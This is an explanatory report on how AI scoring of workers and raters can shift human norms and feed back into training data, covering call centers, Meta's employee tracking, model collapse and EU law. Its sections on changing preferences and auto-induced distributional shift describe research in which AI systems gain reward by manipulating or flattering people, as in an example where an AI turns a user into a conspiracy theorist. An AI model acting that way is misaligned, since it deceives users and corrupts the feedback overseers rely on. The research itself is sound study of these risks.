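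These experiments did not grade participants, and a paid rater who has to match a reference answer has less freedom to teach. The persistence may also reflect habit rather than a stronger concern for fairness.

Some labels may not record a person's judgment. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30 percent of crowd workers used a language model for a text-summarizing task when nobody had told them whether they could. The estimate covers only one task, and the models have changed greatly since. Raters may also have less reason to use a model when comparing two answers, because that takes less effort than writing a summary.

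Scoring could give raters a reason to copy a language model's choices. Suppose a language model wrote a company's reference answers, and the company dismisses raters who match them less than 75 percent of the time. A careful person matches them 70 percent of the time. A rater who asks a similar language model which answer is better, and copies its choice, matches them 85 percent of the time. The company would dismiss the careful rater and keep the one who copies. Its dataset would then contain mostly a model's preferences, recorded under people's names.

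### What Meta recorded

The second path needs no raters, because software records people's work and a developer can use the records later. OpenAI was already collecting one such record for InstructGPT, whose training prompts came mostly from people using an earlier version on its website. A message told them that OpenAI might train on what they typed. Ouyang and colleagues limited each organization to roughly 200 prompts and removed prompts with identifying personal information from the training set.

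In April 2026, Meta began collecting much more extensive data from its own staff under the Model Capability Initiative. Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report on internal memos, lists the data as mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and periodic screenshots. The software tracked US employees' use of particular work apps and websites. According to the memo, employees could improve the company's models "simply by doing their daily work".

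Meta confirmed that it tracked workers' clicks and keystrokes to train AI. A spokesperson told LeadDev that models meant to operate a computer need real examples of people clicking buttons and using menus (*Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI*, 2026). The company also said the data were "not used for any other purpose" (Toohey, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, 2026).

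After weeks of protest, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. This concession to privacy would also affect the data. If people paused whenever they struggled with an unfamiliar program, the recordings would make their work look smoother than it was. In June, Meta paused the whole program after leaving sensitive data exposed (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) still described it as suspended in mid-September.

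In July, 26 employees sued Meta over layoffs that cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce. They allege that Meta also used monitoring data in AI systems that scored, ranked and selected people for dismissal, and that this put anyone who had taken medical or family leave at a disadvantage. The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers* lists the systems named in the complaint, including an AI assistant called Metamate, records of keystrokes and activity, and dashboards of how many tokens each employee had used.

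The complaint connects this scoring to the training program. According to Tilo (2026), in *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*, the complaint alleges that Meta had already deployed the monitoring it later announced as the Model Capability Initiative, and that the software captured browser history, messages and email as well as keystrokes. If this is right, the same records were used for both scoring and training. Tilo also reports Meta's position that its workforce decisions are "made by people".

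No court has found the allegation true. Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs in July but saw "serious questions going to the merits", according to the law firm Manatt in *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*. He also ordered Meta to explain how it had selected four plaintiffs who held work visas. Miller (2026) reports in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* that by late August, Orrick was not persuaded on the existing record that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed, and thought their claims better suited to arbitration.

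Meta's recording of employees' work to train AI is therefore documented, while the dual use of the recordings is alleged. It is only plausible that employees changed how they worked because of a score and that the recordings captured the change. The plaintiffs say that performance reviews depended partly on how much employees used AI, according to Carrier Management (2026). An employee worried about a review might open an AI assistant for a task that was quicker by hand, as some Amazon developers did to climb their leaderboard. A model trained on recordings of that employee would have an example of someone using AI for the task, with nothing to indicate why.

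### From graded calls to training data

All the steps in this path occur in call centers, but in different places. Vendors score calls, and they train AI tools on call recordings. The telesales project in the first section shows that a developer can select top agents' calls and turn them into instructions for a voice agent. But no one has documented a case in which one company's automated score changed how its agents spoke and the changed calls then went into a model's training data.

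A scoring rule can shape the training data even if agents ignore it. Suppose a telephone company has 1,000 recorded calls, and the agent says a particular sympathetic sentence in 300 of them. The company keeps the 100 highest-scoring calls as examples for a new model. If the rule rewards the sentence, 60 of those 100 calls might contain it, which would make it twice as common in the training examples as in the full set of calls.

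If agents do respond to the score, the two effects add up. Once the sentence appears in 600 of the 1,000 calls, and each kind of call has the same chance of selection as before, about 84 percent of the selected calls will contain it. Someone who saw only the selected calls could not tell how much of this came from agents changing their behavior and how much from the company's selection. The distinction matters for the people involved because only the first effect requires retraining anyone.

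Written work can also reach training data, and the employer has less control over it. ICLR publishes its peer reviews online, where anyone assembling a dataset can copy them. In the 2025 trial, some reviewers copied questions word for word from an AI's suggestions into reviews labeled as human. The copied questions are documented in public text, but outsiders usually cannot tell whether a particular developer has trained on them.

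A company could trace the whole path more easily than an outside researcher could. It has transcripts from before and after each change to the rubric, knows which agents were already working there, and can ask its vendor which calls went into training. It could then check whether a phrase became more common after it started earning points, whether it stayed common after the points ended, and how often it appears in the calls the vendor kept.

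## What would such data do to a later model?

Suppose the telephone company retrains its evaluator every quarter on recent calls. By each retraining, the agents have spent three months adjusting to the previous version, so the new version learns from people the last one changed. A small error in the evaluator could then grow, level off or fade, and simple arithmetic shows what determines the outcome.

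### A worked model of drift

Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents consider h sympathetic sentences right for a call, and that h starts at 1. Customers also prefer one such sentence, and agents can tell this from how callers react. This preference, h*, does not depend on the evaluator. The evaluator learns the current norm from recent calls, but with an error of b extra sentences, so its own standard is m = h + b. A company could introduce such an error by training the evaluator only on its highest-scoring calls.

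Each round, agents move a fraction α of the way toward the evaluator's standard and a fraction κ of the way back toward the customers':

h(next) = h + α(m − h) + κ(h* − h) = (1 − κ)h + αb + κh*

The table shows how many sentences agents have added per call if α = 0.3 and b = 1.

| | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained evaluator, no pull from customers (κ = 0) | 1.5 | 3.0 | No limit |
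| Retrained evaluator, some pull (κ = 0.1) | 1.23 | 1.95 | 3 |
| Evaluator never retrained, no pull | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1 |

Without pull from customers, agents add 0.3 of a sentence per round. With a customer pull κ of 0.1, the drift slows and the total added levels off at αb/κ, or 3 sentences. If the company never retrains the evaluator, agents approach its fixed standard and never add more than one sentence. Retraining lets an error of constant size keep moving people.

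The gap between the agents and a retrained evaluator is always one sentence, so a company that tracked how closely its agents agreed with the evaluator would get the same figure in the first round and the tenth, even if the agents had gone from one sympathetic sentence to four.

Agents also become more alike. If everyone moves 30 percent of the way toward the same standard each round and nothing pulls them back, the differences between them shrink to about 17 percent of their original size in five rounds. An agent who used no sympathetic sentences and a colleague who used two would end up about a third of a sentence apart. This happens even if b is zero, so an evaluator that is right on average still reduces variety.

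Real agents are less pliable than this calculation assumes, and may well refuse to add a fifth sympathetic sentence. The evaluator's error may also change direction. If b had a typical size of 1 but was equally likely to be positive or negative each round, ten rounds without customer pressure would typically move practice by about 0.95 sentences instead of 3.

Nobody has measured these quantities in a call center, but Glickman and Sharot's experiment on judging groups of faces gives some idea of them. People working alone chose "more sad" for 56.7 percent of the groups in the first block of trials but only 51.9 percent in later blocks, so they mostly corrected their own bias. When an AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 32.7 percent of the time, compared with 11.3 percent when another person disagreed. This isn't a measurement of α, because switching one answer isn't the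 same as adopting a standard.

The experiment also suggests where an evaluator's error might come from. To learn why their model exaggerated people's slight bias toward "more sad", Glickman and Sharot retrained it on two other sets of labels with the same 3-point bias. When the labels were otherwise accurate, the model's bias stayed at 3 points. When the labels were random, it rose to 50 points, meaning the model always answered "more sad". If labels are noisy, a model can improve its predictions by giving the more common answer more often. A slight shift among raters who often disagree could therefore become a large shift in a model trained on their labels.

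### Labels that hide a shift

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how a temporary or lasting change in raters could pass through the reward model to the language model, which may exaggerate the change as it learns to score highly. Having raters work independently does not prevent this if they have all changed in the same direction. The paper does not estimate how large the effect is in practice.

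Developers might not notice the effect of such data. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had people compare texts and then secretly swapped their choices. The participants failed to detect 91 percent of the swaps. In a separate test, Wu corrupted some of the labels used to train reward models. Corrupting between one-sixth and one-third of the labels halved the strength of the reward signal but barely changed the usual measure of accuracy on pairs of answers. With half the labels corrupted, using the reward model to choose the best of several answers worked no better than choosing at random, even though the model's scores kept rising.

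Wu's experiments show that a standard accuracy check can miss serious damage to the labels. They don't measure norm drift, because corrupted labels are a different problem from a shared change in taste.

A change in who does the rating could also look like a change in norms. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing raters who had given highly inconsistent answers reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. A developer who compared labels from two different years without checking how the raters were selected could easily mistake such an effect for drift.

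### Whose preferences should the model serve?

Alignment methods usually assume that people's preferences stay the same while an AI system learns to satisfy them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. Their formal setup, a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, has five parts:

- S, the possible situations
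- A, the actions available to the AI
- Θ (capital theta), the cognitive states a person might be in, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions
- T, the probabilities of moving to each new situation and cognitive state after an action
- R_θ, a separate reward function for each cognitive state θ

The standard version of this framework has only one reward function, but here a person may judge the same action differently before and after the AI influences them.

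In one example, an AI can show conspiracy content to a man named Bob. Bob initially rates each exposure at −100, but the first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. Three exposures total −300 by his original preferences and +300 by his final ones. Rating each exposure by the preferences he has just before it gives a total of +100. An AI that maximizes this last total will therefore convert him whenever it has time for at least three exposures.

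Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an AI in such situations.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores what they wanted before the AI influenced them |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
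| Natural shifts reward | The preferences they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping them develop further |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how their preferences develop | May leave the AI with little it can do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, with no regard for later steps | Makes the AI less capable and still permits some bad influence, such as clickbait |
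| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could come to have | May permit only inaction |

The last objective lets the AI act only in ways that none of the person's possible selves would consider worse than inaction. Among the permitted policies, the AI picks one that cannot be made better for one self without becoming worse for another.

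Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to the final-reward objective because raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can then gain by persuading or flattering the rater. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* reports a 2026 study by Cheng and others in which flattering AI responses made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, but increased their trust in the AI and their preference for it. If those people were raters, their labels would favor the flattery that had changed them.

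Using people's original preferences seems safer, but an AI may then work to restore preferences that people have outgrown for good reasons. Retraining the reward model may not solve this, since people may say they want to stay in the state the AI has kept them in. A telephone company could have the same problem if it asked its agents every year to confirm the scoring standard.

The eight objectives leave a developer with a trade-off. The developer can restrict the AI to actions that are good by every standard, and risk making it useless, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, and risk being wrong. Identity checks might pass the strictest test, since agents would probably approve of them both before and after a year of scoring. The sympathetic sentence would fail if agents had found it empty before the scoring began. Somebody would then have to judge whether the new norm is legitimate.

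The examples in the paper are deliberately simple, and they assume the developer knows everyone's preferences and how they change. Carroll and colleagues think this strengthens their conclusion, because the trade-off remains even with perfect information. They suggest that the same framework could describe a group's changing norms.

### Gaining by changing the inputs

An AI system might perform better by changing people, yet never learn to do so. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when learning algorithms discover such opportunities. They point out that a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting clicks better or by changing its audience so that clicks are easier to predict. Their term *auto-induced distributional shift* covers any change that a system causes in its own inputs. The change may be welcome, as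 when a collision warning leads a driver to brake and prevents the predicted crash.

In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one made the other easier to predict in the next round. An ordinary learning algorithm almost never exploited this. Krueger and colleagues then kept the same measure of success but added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often predicted more than 0.5 despite the larger immediate error, because those that did so had smaller errors later and were less likely to be replaced.

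The researchers also simulated a news service in which recommendations increased users' interest in a topic and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also changed the audience faster and shifted users' interests further. The additional shift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate. Moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that they couldn't benefit from their own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

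These results are evidence about selection, but they don't show how easily real readers change, because the researchers built that influence into the simulation. For example, suppose a vendor tries 20 versions of a call evaluator in different offices and keeps those that best predict the next month's scores. A version that pushes all agents toward one script might be kept because it makes them predictable, even if the vendor only wanted accurate scores. The optimal model in the earlier probation example reduced its error in much the same way.

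### When people count the same evidence twice

A loop can also lead people to a false belief when the evaluator is unbiased. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines lock-in as a state in which a set of ideas dominates and persists while the alternatives dwindle. In its mathematical model, many users estimate an unknown quantity. Each makes noisy measurements and shares their current belief with an AI, which combines all the beliefs and reports the result. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own beliefs, so they count their evidence twice and become more confident. The AI then learns from their increased confidence.

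The group almost surely fails to converge on the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user's belief, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI's. With 100 users, a trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to cross the threshold. If trust is only 0.05 in each direction, the product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 0.25 and everyone eventually reaches the truth. Above the threshold, chance errors in early measurements grow faster than new measurements can correct them.

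A chatbot with millions of users is not necessarily far above the threshold. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger. They also acknowledge that fact-checking and sources of AI ability that don't depend on human opinion could counteract the loop. Practice on problems with checkable answers is one such source, although this kind of practice may not help with questions of taste.

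The researchers also ran simulations in which a language model played 100 people and an authority those people consulted. The simulated people debated four opinions from the Reddit forum Change My View, including one about whether population decline is good for future generations. Their views converged near one end of the scale on all four topics. But the researchers had instructed them to consult the authority and assigned them a level of trust in it. The simulated people also received no new evidence, whereas real people could ignore the authority or look something up.

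Qiu and colleagues analyzed about 838,000 real conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If models learn from people and then narrow what people think about, variety should fall over time, and it should fall faster when a new version comes out.

Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version changes the researchers could test, although other measures gave different results for one of them. Among the most active 1 percent of users, new versions were associated with less variety in all six analyses, but only two of the results were statistically clear.

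A new version might reduce variety for reasons unrelated to the loop, such as being good at a few popular tasks. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The messages also show what people brought up, not necessarily what they believed. The study is therefore early evidence that something changes when a new model arrives, and weaker evidence that the model's training on earlier users causes the change.

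### Model collapse and what old data can fix

A better-known worry is about AI systems trained on text written by other AI systems. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes *model collapse*, in which successive models gradually lose information about the original data. Rare cases disappear first, and eventually the output may vary little and barely resemble the original data.

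Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose one call in 1,000 is about a customer's death, and a model generates 1,000 calls to train its successor. The chance that none of them concerns a death is about 37 percent. In that case, the successor's training data would include no such calls, and it would be unlikely to produce one for the next model. Shumailov and colleagues identify two other sources of error: models that are too simple to represent the data and training methods that don't find the best fit.

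Researchers tested the idea by repeatedly training a small language model on text generated by its predecessor. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with somewhat confused sentences about architecture. By the fifth generation, the continuation was about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. But when they kept a random 10 percent of the original data in each round, performance declined only slightly.

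Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that the most alarming results depend on discarding old data. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. Errors increased with every round when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed the same or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data. Dataset size did not explain the difference, because models trained on equally large sets of purely machine-written stories still got worse.

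They also proved a version of the result for simple linear models. If new data replace old data, each round adds a similar amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If new data are added to the old, the error added in round i is proportional to 1/i², and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first round's error.

Accumulation worked less well for images of faces. Errors still rose slowly, and the pictures lost details such as glasses. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) summarizes later research that found avoiding collapse requires keeping a non-negligible share of real data. Collapse may also be slow. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that in a simple case, the time until a model forgets a word is roughly proportional to how often the word appeared in the original data.

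*Technohybridism* (2026) contrasts the closed loop of model collapse with an open social loop, in which people or institutions decide which machine-derived contributions persist. Call-center agents hear from customers every day, so they can bring in new information and reject advice that doesn't work. κ represents this in the worked model. But a developer who removes machine-written text from a dataset will keep the agents' calls, along with any machine-derived language in them, because people spoke the words.

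Accumulating old data is also less effective against a systematic error. Suppose the evaluator in the worked model learns from all past rounds of calls, weighted equally, instead of only the latest. With no pull from customers, agents add about 1.7 sentences in ten rounds instead of 3. The drift keeps slowing but never stops, because each new batch of calls comes from people the evaluator has pushed a little further. If the original calls always made up a fifth of the training data and the latest calls the rest, the drift would level off at five sentences.

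Old data can do harm when the new norm is better. A company that kept training on calls from before it introduced identity checks would teach its model that agents may discuss an account with anyone.

### What happens with real people

Much of the research on these loops uses simulated people. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), for example, tests how a language model's confidence changes as simulated people repeat its reports back to it. The face experiment by Glickman and Sharot comes closer to a full loop with human participants. To complete the loop, the researchers would have had to train a second AI on the judgments the first had changed, and then compare the two AIs.

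Experiments from 2026 also put people and AI systems in chains or networks. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) recruited 300 people and compared networks of people, networks of AI agents and evenly mixed networks. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) passed stories through planning, writing, review and revision, and varied whether a person or an AI did each step. Both follow opinions or stories as they pass between participants, but neither follows a model through successive rounds of training. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists the connection between short experiments and long-term change as an open problem.

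*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that biased outputs influence people's decisions, which then enter the next model's training data, so that biases compound with each generation. The worked model gives the same result if the error persists and little else influences people. But the same loop can spread good practice. Suppose the best way to handle a call is three steps away from what agents do now, and the company corrects its evaluator against customers' results so that it always favors that method. At an α of 0.3, the agents would cover 83 percent of the distance in five rounds.

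People can pass on a machine's discovery after the machine is no longer there. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) asked 1,155 people to collect points by choosing routes through a network. The best strategy, which people rarely thought of, was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards later. The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three first-generation players were machines that had learned the strategy. Later players saw the scores of several predecessors and chose one to learn from.

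People kept using the strategy through the last generation in nine of the 15 populations that began with machines, and the other six lost it. Only one of the 15 populations without machines ever found it. In the populations that began with machines, about 30 to 50 percent of people in each later generation could also describe the strategy in writing, which suggests that they understood it and weren't merely copying moves.

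An AI with a known fault may still be a useful teacher. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment with 300 people, some of whom saw probability estimates from an overly cautious AI. People are well calibrated if events they give a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. The improvement in the title might occur because the AI's excess caution offsets people's overconfidence. If so, the benefit would depend on the two errors being in opposite directions, and it could disappear once people were no longer overconfident.

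Brinkmann and colleagues identify three conditions for a machine's discovery to last. It must be hard for people to find on their own, possible for them to learn, and recognizably better than what they did before. In an accompanying simulation, the machines' advantage disappeared when learners picked whom to copy randomly instead of by performance. The experiment met the third condition because the points players saw were what they were trying to earn. A call-center agent who copies the highest-scoring colleague may learn a better way to settle a disputed bill, or may only learn to add another sympathetic sentence.

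## How can drift be detected and limited?

To tell improvement from gaming, a telephone company needs a comparison that the score hasn't influenced, and there are several ways to get one.

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leave randomly chosen teams unscored | What scoring changes, apart from what would have changed anyway | Unscored agents may copy scored colleagues |
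| Have people re-mark calls without seeing the AI's scores | Whether higher scores mean better calls by a human standard | The markers' own standard may move |
| Keep a fixed sample of calls from before the AI arrived | Whether the evaluator or the markers now judge the same call differently | The calls slowly go out of date |
| Introduce scoring at different sites in random order | The effect at early sites, compared with those still waiting | The comparison ends when the last site starts |
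| Stop the scoring | Whether the new behavior lasts | Agents may think the company is still listening |

Leaving whole teams unscored reduces copying, but people on the same team tend to resemble one another, so each extra person adds less information. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of people by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the team size and ρ is the share of the variation in call quality that lies between teams. With 20 teams of 20 agents and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so 400 agents provide about as much information as 138 unrelated ones would.

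Staggered introduction suits a company that wants to score everyone eventually, but the analysis can easily go wrong. Suppose scoring lengthens calls by ten seconds a month for as long as it continues. One site starts in January and another in June. During June, calls get ten seconds longer at both, so comparing the two would suggest that scoring had no effect at the second site. The company has to compare newly scored sites with sites where scoring has not yet started.

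### When the score rises and the human marks don't

Suppose the company's average AI score rises from 70 to 80 in a year, while people who mark a sample of calls at the start and end of the year, without seeing the AI's scores, give an average of 70 both times. The human average may have stayed flat by chance. If marks for individual calls have a standard deviation of 15 points and people mark 50 calls each time, the margin of error on the change in the human average is about 6 points either way. Marking 450 calls each time would reduce it to about 2.

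If chance isn't the reason, at least four explanations fit:

- **Gaming.** Agents have learned which phrases earn points. The gains should then come mostly from questions that are easy to satisfy, and deleting the phrases from a transcript should lower the AI's score but not the human mark.
- **Drift in the rubric.** Somebody reworded a question, or the vendor replaced the model, and the same call now earns more.
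- **Real gains that the markers miss.** Agents may be quoting the right refund more often, which a marker without billing records can't see. Repeat calls and billing errors should then fall.
- **Stricter markers.** The calls have improved, but the markers now expect more.

The fixed sample helps to separate these. The company mixes old calls in with new ones, removes the dates, and has both the AI and the markers assess them again. The results might look like this:

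| Average mark | Old calls, marked last year | Old calls, marked now | New calls, marked now |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI evaluator | 70 | 76 | 80 |
| Human markers | 70 | 64 | 70 |

The evaluator now gives the old calls 6 more points than it did originally, so 6 points of the 10-point rise in its scores come from a change in the evaluator and only 4 from a change in the calls. The markers' average stayed flat because they became 6 points stricter while the calls, by the markers' present standard, improved by 6 points.

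The markers' stricter standard may itself be a result of norm drift. If they work for the company, a year of hearing scored calls may have taught them to find a call cold when it lacks a sympathetic opening. People who have never worked under the system, including customers, should therefore judge the same calls. The company could also play the old calls to its agents every year and ask which ones they would expect a good colleague to make.

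An archive of calls contains customers' voices and financial details, and European data protection law limits how long a company may keep them. Actors could re-record a few hundred calls with the details changed, but that would lose some of what the markers need to hear.

### What employers can do

Human review has some direct support from scored workplaces, where Pannini and Benassi found that agents minded sentiment scores less if a manager could correct them. That finding is about how workers feel, and appeals are a weak defense against drift because agents challenge scores that are too low but have no reason to challenge scores that are too high, such as points given for an empty sentence. Suppose the evaluator misjudges 12 of every 100 answers, six in the agents' favor and six against them. If agents successfully appeal all six errors against them, the remaining six all inflate their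 scores.

To catch drift that complaints don't reveal, a company can also review a random sample of calls that nobody has complained about. Reviewers should mark each call before they see the AI's answers, because people shown an AI's judgment often repeat its mistakes, as Vicente and Matute's volunteers did. Marking calls this way takes more staff time than checking the AI's answers, and the company presumably bought the software to save staff time.

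The case for using several criteria is theoretical. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, several measures help when good work raises all of them and each shortcut raises only one. Scoring a random selection of questions on each call does little by itself, because an agent who knows the full list earns the same average reward for each answer as before. Random selection is more useful when it makes an expensive check affordable. The company might compare the agent's refund with the billing records on one call in 20 and give that check 20 times the weight. The average reward for a correct refund would be the same as if the company checked every call, but the agent's pay would depend more on luck.

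Changing the criteria without warning would make gaming harder, but it could also produce the superstitious habits that Rahman found among freelancers. It would also make this year's scores hard to compare with last year's unless the company rescored a fixed sample.

The ICLR peer-review trial and the experiment Nordqvist describes suggest that people sometimes change their work in response to optional feedback. But neither compared optional feedback with a score that affected pay, so they can't show that optional feedback causes less drift. Some ICLR reviewers copied suggestions word for word, so there is still pressure toward sameness without a bonus. An employer who removes the bonus also gives up an incentive that might have raised effort on the scored task.

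Disclosing scoring criteria spares agents from guessing but makes gaming easier, especially when a criterion is easy to fake. Telling agents that the company scores identity checks does no harm, because they earn the points by checking the caller's identity. But if they learn that "I understand" is worth two points, they have a reason to recite it. An employer that can't safely publish a criterion should probably replace it, since Hardt and colleagues warn that secret rules leak anyway.

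Workers could also help choose the criteria. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, cite an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. Three firms are a small sample, and job quality is a different outcome from drift. But agents who talk to customers all day are likely to know which rubric questions reward empty phrases, and asking them takes little effort. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that employers must talk to workers before choosing a system, and they favor collective bargaining over consultation.

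### What developers can do

A developer that wants an independent view of what makes an answer good could use raters whose pay doesn't depend on agreeing with an AI. It could check their work against facts where possible and have people review the rest. This is slower and more expensive than comparing every label with a model's answer. It also doesn't undo any influence from raters' earlier jobs. Developers could therefore ask about work history and compare raters who have been scored by AI with those who haven't. If the two groups prefer different replies, the difference is worth investigating, although other differences between the groups might explain it.

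Recording disagreement among raters is a less expensive way to detect drift. Many datasets keep only the majority's choice, so a reply that 55 percent of raters prefer gets the same label as one that 95 percent prefer. If support for a warm reply rose from 55 to 95 percent over three years, a dataset of majority labels would show no change. A developer that stores each rater's answer can see the shift. It also has to record how it chose the raters, because removing inconsistent raters can reverse a majority, as Ghafouri and colleagues showed.

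Records of how data were produced would help with workplace recordings too. The record for each call could include the date, the version of the rubric used, whether the score affected pay, and whether the company selected the call for its high score. A developer could then give less weight in training to calls that the score had probably shaped. The records would have to accompany the data from the employer to the vendor and then to the developer. But companies may regard their rubrics as trade secrets, and detailed records make individual agents easier to identify.

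The evidence is strongest for independent reference sets, but it comes from simulations and experiments on AI models. Keeping some of the original data slowed model collapse, but people's norms can move for other reasons. In the previous section's worked model, with some pull from customers, a reference set that cut the evaluator's error from one sentence to 0.2 would reduce the eventual drift from 3 sentences to 0.6.

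A developer needs two reference sets to assess drift. The first is frozen and shows how far a standard has moved, but not whether the change is an improvement. The introduction of identity checks, for example, would appear as a departure. Outsiders mark the second set afresh every year, which can show whether the new practice is better, although their standard may move along with everyone else's. The developer has to pay for this marking each time.

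### Platform workers in the EU

European law already requires some employers to take a few of these steps. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), or Platform Work Directive, covers people who find work through apps and websites. Its rules on automated systems apply to the self-employed as well as to employees, and they are unusually specific:

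- Platforms must tell workers the main parameters behind automated decisions and how much each one counts, and must inform them before making changes that affect how they work (Article 9).
- At least every two years, platforms must evaluate the effects of individual automated decisions, with workers' representatives involved (Article 10).
- Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account (Article 10).
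- Workers can get an explanation of a decision and ask for a review, which the platform must answer in writing within two weeks (Article 11).
- Platforms must consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing such systems. The representatives may bring in an expert, at the platform's expense if it has more than 250 workers in the country (Article 13).

The directive may also cover some raters. Its preamble mentions "microwork" platforms, which distribute small online tasks, such as tagging, to many people. If it does cover them, a rater who works through one of these platforms in Spain could ask how the platform weighs agreement with a reference answer. The directive applies only to work performed in the EU, so it would not cover a rater in the Philippines.

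Only four member states wrote these rules into national law by the deadline of December 2, 2026, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by the day before the deadline. In countries that haven't passed such a law, workers generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform.

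### The AI Act and ordinary employers

The telephone company's agents are not platform workers, so they depend mainly on data protection law and the EU's AI Act. The Act classifies AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as high-risk. Employers that use such a system must assign competent people to oversee it, tell workers and their representatives before using it, and keep its logs for at least six months.

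These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved their starting date from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. It also exempts systems already in use by then unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that installs an evaluator in 2027 could therefore use it for years without these duties. Rewriting a rubric or retraining a model can change a standard a great deal, so much will depend on whether either counts as a significant change in design.

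Many scoring systems also fall outside the AI Act because they aren't AI. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) makes this point about the tools in the OECD's survey of managers. Amazon's barcode-based rate would probably fall outside the Act for the same reason.

### The ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Whether this bans call-center sentiment analysis depends on how the software works.

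The European Commission's guidelines on the EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work include an example of a prohibited practice in which a call center tracks its employees' anger by webcam and voice recognition. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, repeats the example in *Prohibited practices*. But the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the guidelines allow inferring emotions from written text. A vendor could therefore transcribe a call and have a language model rate the agent's warmth from the words. The agent would receive a similar score and might adjust to it in a similar way.

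Other cases are less clear. A call center is allowed to track its customers' emotions, but software that listens to both sides of a conversation can easily pick up the agent's too. For mixed systems, the guidelines say only that employees should not be tracked and that safeguards should be sufficient. The Future of Privacy Forum also finds it unclear whether the ban covers software that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a transcription tool. According to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the guidelines allow call centers to use voice-based tools for personal training if they don't share the results with HR. This resembles the idea of feedback that doesn't affect pay.

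The European Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* that the guidelines aren't binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the ban means. Data protection law can also restrict sentiment analysis. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analyzing emotions in recorded calls.

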